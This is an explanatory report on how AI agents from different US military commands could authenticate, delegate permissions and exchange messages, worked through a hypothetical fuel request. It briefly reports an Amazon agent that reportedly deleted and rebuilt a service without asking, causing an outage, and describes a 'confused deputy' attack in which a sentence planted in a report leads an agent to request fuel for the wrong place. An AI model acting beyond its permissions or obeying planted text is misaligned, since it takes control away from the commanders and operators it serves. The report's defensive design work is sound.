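# AI agents from different military commands: how they communicate, how their intent is judged, and how commanders steer them

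## Why AI agents from different commands now have to work together

An AI agent is software built around an AI model that carries out a task over several steps, using tools and memory, with limited human direction. In 2026 the United States armed forces began to let almost anyone in their workforce build one, and personnel have since built hundreds of thousands. Most of these agents do office work for the person or unit that made them. But planners expect agents from different commands to request information and action from one another, much as staff officers now do by telephone and email. A command is a military organisation under one commander, with its own authority, forces and networks, so connecting the agents of two commands means connecting two lines of authority as well as two pieces of software.

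### What an agent is

An agent is built around a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text that takes in text and produces text. The model needs tools to do anything else, such as opening a file, searching a database, sending an email or ordering supplies. The agent's memory is a stored record of its goal, the steps it has taken so far and their results.

A control loop connects these parts. An ordinary program sends the model the goal, the record and a list of available tools. The model's output names a next step, such as a query to a fuel database with the depot's number filled in. The program runs the query, adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model. The loop ends when the model's output marks the task finished, when it reaches a limit on steps or time, or when a person stops it. A message from another agent enters the same record as more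 text for the model to use.

A chatbot answers the user's message and then does nothing until the user writes again. An agent acts on its instructions. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* gives replying to emails and updating software as examples. It also describes an Amazon agent called Kiro, which reportedly caused a 13-hour outage when it upgraded a software service by deleting it and starting over, without asking anyone. The same model can run in both a chatbot and an agent, but the agent's output triggers other programs, so a mistake can take effect before a person has read the output.

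Researchers have not settled on one definition of an AI agent. In *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI*, Rickli and Knappe (2026) divide an agent's architecture into modules for perception, cognition, action and learning. They treat agency as a matter of degree, which increases as a system's goals and surroundings grow more complex and as it adapts and works with less supervision. They include collaboration with people or other agents among an agent's core functions. They also stress that people set the broad goals of present systems and delegate to them. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. In a military setting, the principal has a rank, a commander and limits on what he or she may ask for.

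### How a military divides authority

*Beyond Linear Planning*, published by the US Marine Corps University, notes in its discussion of AI agents that military planning has traditionally relied on hierarchical command structures. The US armed forces place most of their operational forces under combatant commands, each responsible for a region, such as Europe or the Pacific, or for a function, such as transport. These commands contain smaller ones. A commander's staff works in numbered directorates: 1 for personnel, 2 for intelligence, 3 for operations, 4 for logistics, 5 for plans, and 6 for communications. A directorate prepares decisions and passes them on in the commander's name, but it does not command the units that carry them out.

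Commanders can order a fuel company to move if they command it or have operational control of it (authority to organise it and give it tasks), but not if they are only entitled to its support. In American joint doctrine, a senior commander sets up a support relationship between two subordinates. The supported commander states what help is needed, where and by when, and the supporting commander chooses the units and methods and weighs the request against other duties. If the supporting commander cannot meet the need in full, that commander refers the question to the senior commander, who sets the priority.

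The same message, "Send 40,000 litres by 0600", is an order from one colonel and a request from another. Officers know which colonels can give them orders, but an agent that receives only the wording has to get that information from another source.

### What is already in use

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, its platform for commercial AI tools, in December 2025. It started with Google's Gemini models and has since added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), so it no longer depends on one supplier. On 10 March 2026 Google added Agent Designer (Kelly, 2026, *Gemini for Government*), which builds an agent from a user's description of a task in ordinary language, with no coding. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) says in *Launch of Agent Designer* that the agents can carry out multi-step tasks, take in various data sources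 and "be shared with teams for immediate deployment". An analyst's private agent can therefore become another team's tool within the day.

A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense that by mid-April, personnel had built over 103,000 agents in less than five weeks and run them in more than 1.1 million sessions, or about eleven sessions per agent. A session is one use of one agent by one user. Since a popular agent can account for thousands of sessions a week, many agents probably saw very little use.

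Later counts of agents differ. On 23 June, a release by the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2026) put the total at "hundreds of thousands". About a week later, the office's head, Cameron Stanley, spoke of more than 100,000, perhaps repeating the April figure (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). The highest count, more than half a million, comes from *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a Defense One page sponsored by Google, which supplies the tool. The number of people on the platform has certainly grown. The June release counted 1.6 million who had ever used it, and in September *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a weekly figure above that total.

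Most of this is staff work on unclassified networks. Popular agents draft after-action reports and staff estimates, which set out what an operation would require, and the user is supposed to check the draft. Jacob Glassman, a Pentagon research official, described a short-handed team that used the platform to write a report to Congress and called the report their best in five years, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*. The Pentagon has published no error rates or accuracy figures for the platform's output, according to The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, so the claims of quality are supported only by statements from people who promote it.

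Some agents have moved closer to operations. Army Cyber Command began in April with agents for a handful of roles, such as data engineer, and has since mapped out agents for an entire cyber protection team, its commander said in October, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). A person must still approve each action. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes another agent, which a Pentagon task force built in a tent at Fort Campbell alongside soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division. It cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, and the task force then enlisted the division's cyber officers to help spread its use. The same team made a reporting agent for the World Cup task force with personnel from the FBI, the Coast Guard and the military. These tools already cross organisational lines, but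 in both accounts people spread them, and neither article describes one organisation's agent making requests of another's.

### What the Pentagon plans

Agent Network comes closer to that. The Pentagon unveiled the project, which the CDAO leads in partnership with the Pacific, Southern and European commands, on 25 June 2026. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The department wrote that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". The technology comes from Palantir, which makes the military's Maven Smart System, and Lumbra, a newer company that coordinates AI tools. MeriTalk reported that officials want to offer agents through a common network so that individual units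 need not build stand-alone tools. Much of the announcement, including the part about testing, is in the future tense. It describes agents that inform commanders, but not one command's agent drawing on another command's trucks or fuel. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) reported continuing concerns about the power and governance of software agents. The CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office in November, and its programmes continue under the new name, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

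Major General Robert Kinney, chief AI officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies military intelligence to the whole department, has given the fullest public description of agents talking across a headquarters. In DefenseScoop's *DIA’s artificial intelligence chief envisions ‘agent-to-agents’ interactions that support military operations*, Kinney imagines a combatant command where a collection management agent, which helps decide what the sensors should look at, talks to an operations agent in the 3 directorate and perhaps to agents for fires (artillery and missile strikes). Those agents in turn talk to a logistics agent in the 4 directorate and to others in the 5 and 6. Kinney would accept a human on the loop, who watches and can intervene, for work whose effects can be undone, but he wants a human in the loop every time for fires and other irreversible acts.

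According to ExecutiveGov's *Maj. Gen. Robert Kinney on DIA's AI Sprint, MCP Adoption*, Kinney hoped the agency would be building agents, and then agents that work with other agents, within about a year. He expected the main effort on agent-to-agent interaction to come in two to five years. The DIA was still building what he called the "pipes" for data. It plans to pair agents with older data before giving them missions, and it considers how agents interact a question of tradecraft that needs more work.

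In combat, too, US forces have already used AI tools. They used them in the 2026 war on Iran to synthesise intelligence, help prioritise targets and put together strike packages, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). But agents were still to come, and the article predicted that militaries would adopt them over the next few years.

Data policy may make that happen sooner. In October Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's deputy head, told an audience that the department's leaders expect every component to share its data for decision-making. At the same event the Defense Logistics Agency, which handles roughly 13 billion transactions, described its work on a single authoritative source of supply data, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026). Once one command's agent can read another command's stock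 levels, an obvious next step is for it to request some of the stock.

### Other armed forces

Britain and China are also building AI into command, though public accounts seldom describe systems of separate agents. The British Army's ASGARD, a digital targeting web, collects battlefield data and helps headquarters find targets and coordinate strikes. General Roly Walker, the head of the army, says it cut a corps planning cycle from 72 hours to one, according to Digi24's *Un moment «tanc versus cal» al secolului nostru*. *ARX robot first to plug into British Army’s ASGARD network* (West, 2026) reported in November 2026 that a ground robot had fed targets into ASGARD in Kenya, which the manufacturer claims made the process ten times faster. In June the UK government also set up a taskforce to bring AI into intelligence processing and military planning, as announced in *New taskforce to put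 AI on the UK's frontline*.

CSET's *China’s Military AI Wish List* examines procurement requests which show that the Chinese military has sought AI decision-support systems for its commanders. In August it presented a system that helps commanders and pilots rank targets and allocate resources for mass air strikes (Semafor, *China’s military unveils AI system for coordinating air strikes*, 2026). The Chinese design closest to a team of agents is a satellite system in which a language model interprets a request and plans the work, and agents carry out the parts and coordinate among themselves (The Star, *China unveils AI system to automate satellite targeting and surveillance*, 2026). Those agents all work under one planner, which makes coordination easier than it is among agents that answer to different commanders.

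Chinese military writers insist that people will keep the final decision. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, studied how the army's newspaper covers the subject. The number of articles saying that commanders have the last word rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, according to a summary of his essay in UNIAN's *Китай хоче замінити генералів штучним інтелектом, і це рецепт катастрофи*. Lim worries that officers who fear a purge will overstate their units' readiness, and that AI will make the false figures seem confirmed. The concern applies beyond China, because an agent that asks another command what it has in stock gets whatever people there recorded, accurate or not.

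### One fuel request, three problems

In a hypothetical case, Command B's operations agent must get 40,000 litres of fuel to an area by 0600, working from a report by Command A's intelligence agent. Command C's logistics agent controls 120,000 litres, but C's commander wants 90,000 kept in reserve. That leaves 30,000 litres, which is 10,000 less than B needs to deliver. B may request support from C but cannot command C's units.

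C can spare 30,000 litres, 10,000 short of the request. Its agent could offer that amount, if C's commander lets it commit that much without asking. It could also fill the whole order, but that would leave 80,000 litres in the tanks, 10,000 below the reserve, and the software would have overruled C's commander. The decision to use the reserve belongs to that commander, or to a senior officer over both B and C.

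One problem is how the agents communicate. B's message has to reach C's network in a form that C's agent can process, with proof of who sent it and on what authority. Both sides have to agree on whether 0600 is local or Greenwich time, and whether "30,000 available" is a promise or only a stock report. C's answer may also disclose too much. At the November event that MeriTalk covered, Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom described an AI system that combines maintenance, supply and deployment records, each properly protected, into an assessment of which units are vulnerable. Information about C's reserve could contribute to such an assessment.

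Another question is what an agent intends, meaning what it is trying to do and whose purpose that serves. Suppose C's agent receives a request for 40,000 litres. The request may reflect a plan that B's commander has approved, or a draft that nobody has approved. B's agent may have misread A's report, or someone may have tampered with it. The message could look the same in every case. Knowing which model runs inside B's agent would help a little, but that can be hard to establish. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned, in a joint report on Chinese AI models, that anyone can download, adapt and rename an openly released model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

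The remaining problem is how commanders keep the agents working towards the purpose they set and within the limits they gave. Suppose B's commander changes the plan at 0300, when C's drivers are already loading. B's commander can stop B's agent but has no authority over C's trucks. Or suppose C's agent grants a dozen small requests overnight, each reasonable by itself, and the reserve is down to 70,000 litres by morning. Army Cyber Command has its people check their agents' work daily and retrain the agents where necessary, which is feasible because both belong to one headquarters. In the fuel case, no one below the senior commander has authority over all three agents, and that commander may not learn of the request until the fuel has gone.

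## Establishing who an agent is and what it may ask for

When B's request for 40,000 litres of fuel arrives on C's network, C's agent has to check who sent it (authentication) and whether the sender may ask for that much (authorisation). *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) adds auditability, meaning that every party can confirm that nobody has altered the claims and credentials.

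B's agent has to check C's agent too. An impostor could accept the order in C's name, and B's units would then wait for trucks that nobody had sent. South and colleagues describe a civilian version in which a malicious agent poses as a hospital and files false claims with an insurer's agent.

### From registration to expiry

South and colleagues build on two standards that websites have used widely for years. OAuth 2.0 lets a user give one service limited access to an account on another, as when a calendar application reads an airline itinerary. OpenID Connect adds proof of who the user is. The paper is a proposal and reports no experiment.

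An officer in B's headquarters first logs in to an identity provider, the service that verifies accounts, and registers the agent there. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) separates ownership, which ties an agent to the person responsible for it, from delegation, which gives the agent a right to act for a limited time. This distinction is useful in a headquarters because the major who looks after the agent may have no personal authority to request fuel. B's commander would then have to grant the permission.

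The agent then receives a credential, a small file with a digital signature. The issuer makes the signature with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If someone changes even one digit in the file, the check fails. South and colleagues' design uses three such files, called tokens. The first identifies the user, and the second identifies the agent and can list its capabilities and limits. The third, the delegation token, sets out what the user allows the agent to do. The user signs it, and it refers to the other two, so nobody can simply move the permission to a different agent.

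A credential proves only that the sender holds the right key. An intruder who copies the key can send messages under the agent's name, and so can new software that a well-meaning officer has installed in place of the agent's own. Binding the credential to the exact software partly solves this problem. A protected area of the processor computes a fingerprint of the running program and signs it, and the recipient compares it with the fingerprint of the approved version. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal that reports no experiment, would have the delegating party make this comparison before it hands over sensitive data. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes building the check into OpenID Connect.

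The fingerprint covers the program, but an agent's behaviour also depends on its memory and on any other agents it calls. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, point out that sub-agents can join a system after its certification, and that a system which accumulates memory is no longer the one that testers examined, even if nobody has declared a change. B's agent could pass the check because its code has not changed since last week, even if its memory is very different.

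Next, someone with the authority grants the permissions. South and colleagues would let people write these in ordinary language but would not enforce that wording directly, because a phrase like "sensitive data" can change meaning with context. A model translates the sentence into fixed fields, a person corrects and approves them, and conventional software enforces the result. For example, "Get the northern force the fuel it needs tonight" might become fields that allow the agent only to make requests, only for fuel, for one delivery area and at most 40,000 litres. The person can miss an error in the translation, and is more likely to in a longer policy.

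Tomašev and colleagues would base an agent's permissions on the stakes of its work. An agent that does routine, reversible work could hold standing permissions. One that controls something critical would get permission only for the duration of a task, with a person's approval where appropriate. By that standard, C's agent might have standing permission to read the stock table but would need fresh permission to commit fuel.

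Each time someone passes authority on, the system adds a link to the delegation chain, the record of who gave what authority to whom. Every permission also has an end time. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, a delegation expires automatically at that time, and the owner can revoke it sooner if the agent misbehaves. Unlike expiry, revocation works only if whoever is checking the credential is told about it.

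### Passing a permission on

Suppose B's commander allows the operations agent to request at most 40,000 litres until 0600, and to pass that permission on once. The operations agent gives the job to a supply sub-agent, but mistakenly allows it to request up to 60,000 litres until 0800.

A permission can be treated as the set of all requests that it allows. The sub-agent may make only those requests that fall both within its parent's permission and within the new grant:

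P(sub-agent) = P(parent) ∩ G

Here G is the new grant and ∩ means intersection, the part that two sets share. The intersection of two upper limits is the smaller one, and the intersection of two end times is the earlier one.

| | Parent's permission | New grant | What the sub-agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel | up to 40,000 litres | up to 60,000 litres | up to 40,000 litres |
| End time | 0600 | 0800 | 0600 |
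| Passing it on | once | once | not at all |

A request for 60,000 litres falls within the sub-agent's grant but outside the parent's permission, so C's agent must refuse it. C's agent has to check the whole chain to catch this, because the request would pass a check of the sub-agent's grant alone. If the operations agent had made a narrower grant, such as 25,000 litres until 0400, those would be the sub-agent's limits.

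Tomašev and colleagues suggest a token that enforces this rule. Each holder can add a restriction before passing the token on, so permissions can never grow along the chain. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) confines a delegate to a subset of the delegator's permissions and lets the delegator set how many times those permissions can be passed on. Such a limit is useful because, as Tomašev and colleagues note, an agent may be competent at its own task and still judge poorly whether another agent deserves trust. They suggest that an agent like this consult an outside verifier before delegating.

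The intersection rule does not cover repeated requests. The sub-agent could ask for 25,000 litres at 0100 and another 25,000 at 0200. Each request is within B's allowance of 40,000 litres, but the total exceeds it. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes checking both the single request and the running total. The system reserves the amount before it issues a single-use credential. After the request at 0100, 15,000 litres of B's allowance would remain, so the request at 0200 would fail. The system checks and reserves the amount in one indivisible step, so two simultaneous requests cannot both claim the same litres.

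B's permission limits only what B's agent may ask for. A separate permission from C's commander limits what C's agent may promise, so a valid request does not by itself give B access to C's reserve.

Existing products do not yet support such chains well. The designers of OAuth 2.0 assumed that a person would consent on the spot and that there would be a single handover, from one application to one service. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no production-ready standard lets every service along a chain of several agents trace the authority back to the person who first gave it. C could shorten the chain to one link by insisting that B's operations agent make all requests itself. The specialised sub-agent could then no longer contact C directly, but today's tools could check the shorter chain.

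### A valid request can still be wrong

A request can pass every check and still be one that B's commander does not want. The signatures show that B's agent sent the request and that the commander had allowed requests of this kind. They do not show why the agent sent this one, so a request based on an unapproved draft would also pass.

An outsider can also exploit the gap. Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when someone without authority tricks it into using its own. A sentence planted in a report could lead B's agent to request fuel for the wrong place, even though the agent's credentials were valid. Tomašev and colleagues cite this danger as a reason to grant sensitive permissions only when a task needs them. The planted sentence would then work only during the task and within the task's limits.

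Payment systems offer a closer check on what the owner wants. *Provable Authority* describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user signs an authorisation that a digital fingerprint ties to the contents of one transaction. For a fuel request, B's duty officer would sign for 40,000 litres, at a stated place, by 0600. C's agent would then have proof that a person had approved this specific request, not just requests in general. The proof is less reliable if the officer signs without checking the details. South and colleagues warn of prompt fatigue, in which people who are often asked for approval start giving it without proper review. Signing therefore makes most sense for the few requests where a mistake would be serious.

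### Whose identity, which registry and for how long

The quickest way to give an agent access is to let it use its owner's login. According to FedScoop's commentary *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, this gives the agent all of the owner's access rights, and the log shows only that the owner's account opened a system, not whether the owner or the agent did it. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, would not give an agent his own privileges, according to MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026).

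South and colleagues describe a subtler problem in a hypothetical case. A diagnostic agent logs in as a doctor, and the hospital's portal gives it a specialist's video assessment. The agent can process only text, so it makes its diagnosis without the video, and the doctor overlooks the standard caveat at the end. If the agent had logged in under its own identity, with its limits listed, the portal could have called for a human review. Separate identities add administrative work. The Pentagon's platform has hundreds of thousands of agents, and someone has to register each one that needs access, keep its entry current and remove it when its owner moves to another post.

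The registry can be central or federated. A central registry gives every command one place to look up an agent or cancel its credential, but an observer there could also watch everything. South and colleagues note that an identity provider can track an agent's dealings across many services. A list of which units asked for fuel, and when, would be valuable military intelligence. In a federated system, each command keeps its own registry and accepts credentials from the others under an agreement, so B and C must settle in advance whose signatures they will accept. According to the passage Microsoft quotes in its guidance, the Pentagon's zero trust plan allows either arrangement and requires the identity system to include devices and service accounts as well as people.

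Short-lived credentials limit the damage from theft, because a stolen token is useful only until it expires. In August 2025 attackers stole access tokens belonging to Drift, an AI sales agent that its customers had connected to their records. The tokens gave broad access that people rarely reviewed, and the attackers used them to take data from more than 700 organisations, according to *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here* by Kovalsky, who works for a company that sells security products. As a further precaution, *AI Identity* describes keeping the real credentials in a vault and giving the agent only a reference to them.

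### Zero trust and the missing identity system

Zero trust is a security approach that checks every request for access, wherever in the network it comes from. The US National Security Agency's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Discovery Phase* applies this approach to people, devices and applications. Zero trust is used with least privilege, the rule that each user gets only the access a task requires.

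Agents strain that rule. In August 2026 Douglas Cossa, chief information officer of the US intelligence community, said that AI had turned zero trust on its head. Agencies had moved from giving users as little access as possible to giving an agent everything it needs to work independently (Breaking Defense, *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity ‘on its head’*, 2026). The conflict is more serious when people can't predict what an agent will need. B's fuel agent needs only a short list of permissions. An intelligence agent that follows a lead from one database to the next has no such list, so its owner must either grant too much access at the start or interrupt it at each new database.

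Cossa's answer begins with a common identity system, which government agencies do not have. He described the requirement as a digital birth certificate for every agent, person and device. Detailed rules would then set which data each identity can access. His office planned to start pilots in operational settings in autumn 2026, but no results were public by early December. It is unclear how the system would handle an agent that changes after its certificate is issued.

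ExecutiveGov's *Intelligence Community CIOs Warn Autonomous AI Agents Are Reshaping Cyber Threat Landscape* (2026) reports that roughly 600 organisations connect to the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, a top-secret network these agents would use. In the same article, Edacheril Mathew, the DIA's chief information officer, argued for clear limits on what agents may do, since one system's actions could affect every connected network.

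Existing checks also suit agents poorly. Kovalsky writes that zero trust systems look for human signals, such as a login from an unusual place. Once logged in, an agent can make many calls during a session without triggering a new check. The remedy in the fuel case is to check permission at each request, not just at login. In May 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence partners advised agencies to establish exactly what an agent can reach before giving it access, but Kovalsky doubts that many could do so on demand.

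Audit findings support some of that doubt. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found in November that 17 of 22 civilian agencies had not fully addressed selected zero trust planning guidance, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026). Some agencies had incomplete lists of their users and assets. The audit did not cover the military. At the Pentagon, 20 of 24 major IT programmes had begun to adopt zero trust by 2025, though that figure does not measure how far they had got.

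### US standards for agent identity

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is trying to turn existing identity standards into guidance for AI agents. It began in February 2026 with a paper. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions, and how an agent could prove its authority for a particular act. It also listed candidate standards, including OAuth, OpenID Connect, SPIFFE (which gives running programs their own cryptographic identities) and SCIM (which creates, updates and removes identities across several systems). The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

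In August, Fisher (2026) argued in *Back to the Future* that agents need the same identity foundation as people and other software. In October, Booth and three colleagues (2026) set out ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026). Under these principles, each agent should have an identity that is distinct from those of the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and a person should step in when the stakes rise. Its actions should go into a record it cannot alter. Designers should also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, so that a model that has read a hostile instruction cannot widen its own permissions.

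NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle. It plans demonstrations and then a practice guide, but the notice for a talk by Galluzzo on 10 November still described the demonstration project as planned. In mid-November, the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, was still inviting comments. (NCCoE is NIST's cybersecurity centre, and "SI", for super intelligence, is the term federal agencies now use for AI.)

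Booth and colleagues limited the project's initial scope to agents inside an enterprise, where the organisation can see and control them, and left out external agents from untrusted sources. Two American commands might count as one enterprise if they share an identity system, but an ally's or contractor's agent could easily fall outside it. For now, whoever connects B and C has to choose the standards, write the agreement between the registries and test the refusals, including the one for 60,000 litres.

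### When the network is cut

Suppose both headquarters lose contact with the identity provider at 0200, while a radio link between B and C still works. If B's agent must renew its credential every hour, that credential expires by 0300. C's agent then refuses a request that B's commander still wants carried out. NSA's *Device Pillar* gives a similarly strict example for ordinary equipment, in which the inventory system quarantines a device with an expired certificate until someone renews the certificate.

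If the credential lasts until 0600, C's agent can keep accepting it until then using only a copy of the issuer's public key, stored before the link failed. South and colleagues point to verifiable credentials, a web standard for signed statements that the recipient can check without always relying on a central provider. But they warn that skipping the exchange with the provider makes it less certain that a token is still current. If B's commander withdraws the permission at 0300 and cannot reach C, C's agent may honour it for another three hours.

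No credential lifetime removes this trade-off, but a commander can reduce the harm in advance. B's agent could carry a second, smaller permission for use when the provider is out of reach, say 10,000 litres until 0600. Anything larger would need a radio call between the two duty officers. That keeps a small supply moving and limits what a stolen or outdated credential can obtain.

Running totals need similar preparation. If C has two depots that cannot reach each other, each could approve B's full allowance of 40,000 litres without knowing that the other had done the same. Dividing the allowance beforehand, with 25,000 litres at one depot and 15,000 at the other, keeps the total within the limit, although B may then need more from one depot than that depot can approve. The depots' clocks also have to be right. If B's credential expires at 0600, a depot whose clock runs ten minutes slow will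 accept it until 0610.

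## Choosing how agents exchange messages

Even after B's agent and C's agent can check each other's credentials, they need a message protocol, which is a set of agreed rules for the form, order and meaning of their messages. When different teams build the agents, the protocol has to define beforehand which messages count as promises. Two staff officers on the telephone can manage without a protocol because either can interrupt to ask whether the other is making a promise.

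### What a protocol has to settle

B's agent must first discover that C has an agent for fuel, where to reach it and what kinds of message it can process. It then sends its request, and C's agent accepts or refuses. An acceptance must look different from a message that only confirms receipt. If C's system confirms at 0010 that the request has arrived, and B's agent treats this as acceptance, B's staff will stop looking for fuel elsewhere.

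Loading and driving take hours, so B needs progress reports and eventually a result. The two commands must agree on whether the job is finished when C promises the fuel or when the fuel reaches B's tanks hours later. C also needs separate error messages for different causes, because B should try another depot if C has no fuel to spare, but ask again in ten minutes if C's stock database is down. Cancellation is harder, because B's message may arrive after the trucks have left. C must then tell B whether the job stopped and, if not, how far it had got.

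C cannot make B buy from the same supplier, so it makes sense to consider open protocols before a closed system in which one supplier decides how agents exchange messages. *Stove-Piped Systems Will Strangle Advanced AI in the Cradle* (Krokowski, 2025) also argues against relying on a closed system. Its example is an imagined drone attack on an island base, not a trial, in which operators lose time carrying results by hand from one closed AI tool to another. Krokowski works for Booz Allen, a contractor that develops military software.

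### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an agent to a tool or a source of data. Model Context Protocol (2026), the maintainers' announcement of the current version, reports close to half a billion downloads a month of the main software kits. Military users are adopting MCP too. DefenseScoop reported in August that the Defense Intelligence Agency is building an MCP connection to its intelligence data.

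Under MCP, C would run a server that offers tools such as "read fuel stock" and "reserve fuel". B's agent gets the list of tools, then calls one by name and supplies the quantity and place. The server returns either a finished result or a notice that it needs more input, such as a missing delivery point. If it needs more input, B's agent repeats the original call with the answer attached. For long jobs, an optional extension lets the agent check progress.

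The version of 28 July 2026 made the Model Context Protocol stateless, meaning the server does not need to store earlier exchanges. Every request now carries the protocol version and the sender's capabilities (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026), so any copy of the server can answer it. This helps a headquarters that has just lost a machine. The sender should also give its name and version, but these do not prove its identity because any sender can enter any name.

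Agents prove permission through a separate layer, which Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes optional. If C turns it on, B's agent must attach an access token to each request. C's server must check that the token was issued for it, and may not pass the token to another server. If the token does not cover the operation, the server should refuse and name the missing permission. C decides what permissions exist and whether any of them covers 40,000 litres. According to SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges*, the July overhaul moved important security duties from the protocol to developers and operators.

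MCP works better for asking about C's stock than for requesting some of it, because a tool carries out any call its rules allow. If B's agent can call "reserve fuel" directly, C's agent has no part in the decision, and C must write every consideration about its reserve into the tool's rules beforehand.

### Agent2Agent

Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent hand work to another. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), Google published the protocol in April 2025, version 1.0 followed in March 2026, and the project joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation that August. A2A is designed for agents that cannot see each other's tools, memory or plans. This fits two commands well, because C does not want to show B its planning.

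C's agent publishes an agent card, a file that lists the agent's skills, network addresses and accepted login methods. B's agent reads the card and sends a message. C's agent can reply at once or open a task, which has its own number and moves through a fixed set of states. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines each state, but some definitions are less precise than a logistics officer would want.

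| Step | What A2A provides | What B and C must still agree |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | An agent card at a standard address | Which agents are on the approved list |
| Request | A message with text, files or structured data | Names and units of the data fields |
| Acceptance or refusal | "Submitted" for receipt, "rejected" for refusal | Which message commits C to deliver |
| Progress | "Working", "input required", "authorisation required" | How often to report, and over which link |
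| Result | "Completed", with any output attached | Whether that means promised or delivered |
| Error | "Failed", and named error messages | When to retry and when to call a person |
| Cancellation | An attempt to stop the task | What happens to trucks already on the road |

The most important gap is the lack of a task state that means C has promised to deliver. "Submitted" means that C's system has acknowledged the task, and "working" means that C's agent is processing it. The definitions allow C's agent to work on a request for two hours and then reject it. B and C could agree that only a signed reply with a quantity and a delivery time binds C. An offer of 30,000 litres fits the existing states better, because C's agent can set the task to "input required" and ask whether B will take the smaller amount.

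If the full 40,000 litres would cut into the reserve, C's agent can pause the task at "authorisation required" until C's commander decides. A2A standardises this pause but deliberately leaves open what the approval covers, how long it lasts and how to withdraw it, according to *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) from AGNTCY, a project that builds identity tools for agents. The agent must not assume that one approval covers later messages on the same task. C therefore has to write those terms itself, for example "30,000 litres from the reserve, this delivery only, until 0600".

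AGNTCY points out that an A2A request also has no field naming the operation the sender wants, so the receiving agent has to infer it from the content. An MCP request carries the tool's name in a header, so a gateway at the edge of C's network could block every MCP call to "reserve fuel" without reading further, but it couldn't filter A2A requests this way.

A2A also lacks a standard registry of agents, and it describes skills only by names, tags and examples, as Ghumare notes. A skill that C lists as "fuel support" might cover diesel but not aviation fuel. The card can carry a signature, but B must still decide whether to trust the organisation that signed it.

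### Free text, fields or both

Both protocols can carry the fuel request as ordinary prose:

> Northern force is running low. Can you get 40,000 of fuel to the crossing by 0600? We've cleared it with the boss.

An officer who knows B's staff might need nothing more. As a structured message, the same request could look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Request number | B-0417 |
| Type | Request for support |
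| Sender | Operations agent, Command B |
| Authority | Commander B, delegation valid until 0600Z |
| Item and quantity | Diesel, 40,000 litres; 20,000 or more still useful |
| Place | Crossing 3, with grid reference |
| Deadline | Deliver by 0600Z |
| Classification label | SECRET, releasable to Commands B and C |
| Expiry | Lapses at 0230Z unless C has accepted |

The prose version leaves out the unit. If the sender meant US gallons, forty thousand is about 151,000 litres, more than C has. The prose also leaves out the time zone, which the Z (for Greenwich time) supplies in the version with fields. "The boss" could be B's commander or a major on the night shift. A language model will usually fill such gaps with sensible guesses, but nobody at C sees that they are guesses. When a message has fields, ordinary software can reject it for lacking a unit before any model reads it.

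The type field marks the message as a request, which C's agent may decline. If the message gets stuck on a failed link and arrives at 0500, C's agent can see from the expiry time that it should be discarded. With the prose version, the agent might send trucks that could not arrive before the deadline.

Fields do not catch a wrong value that is correctly formatted. For example, B's agent can enter 40,000 when the plan calls for 14,000. Fields also do not help if B and C use "diesel" for different grades, so the two commands need a shared dictionary of terms as well.

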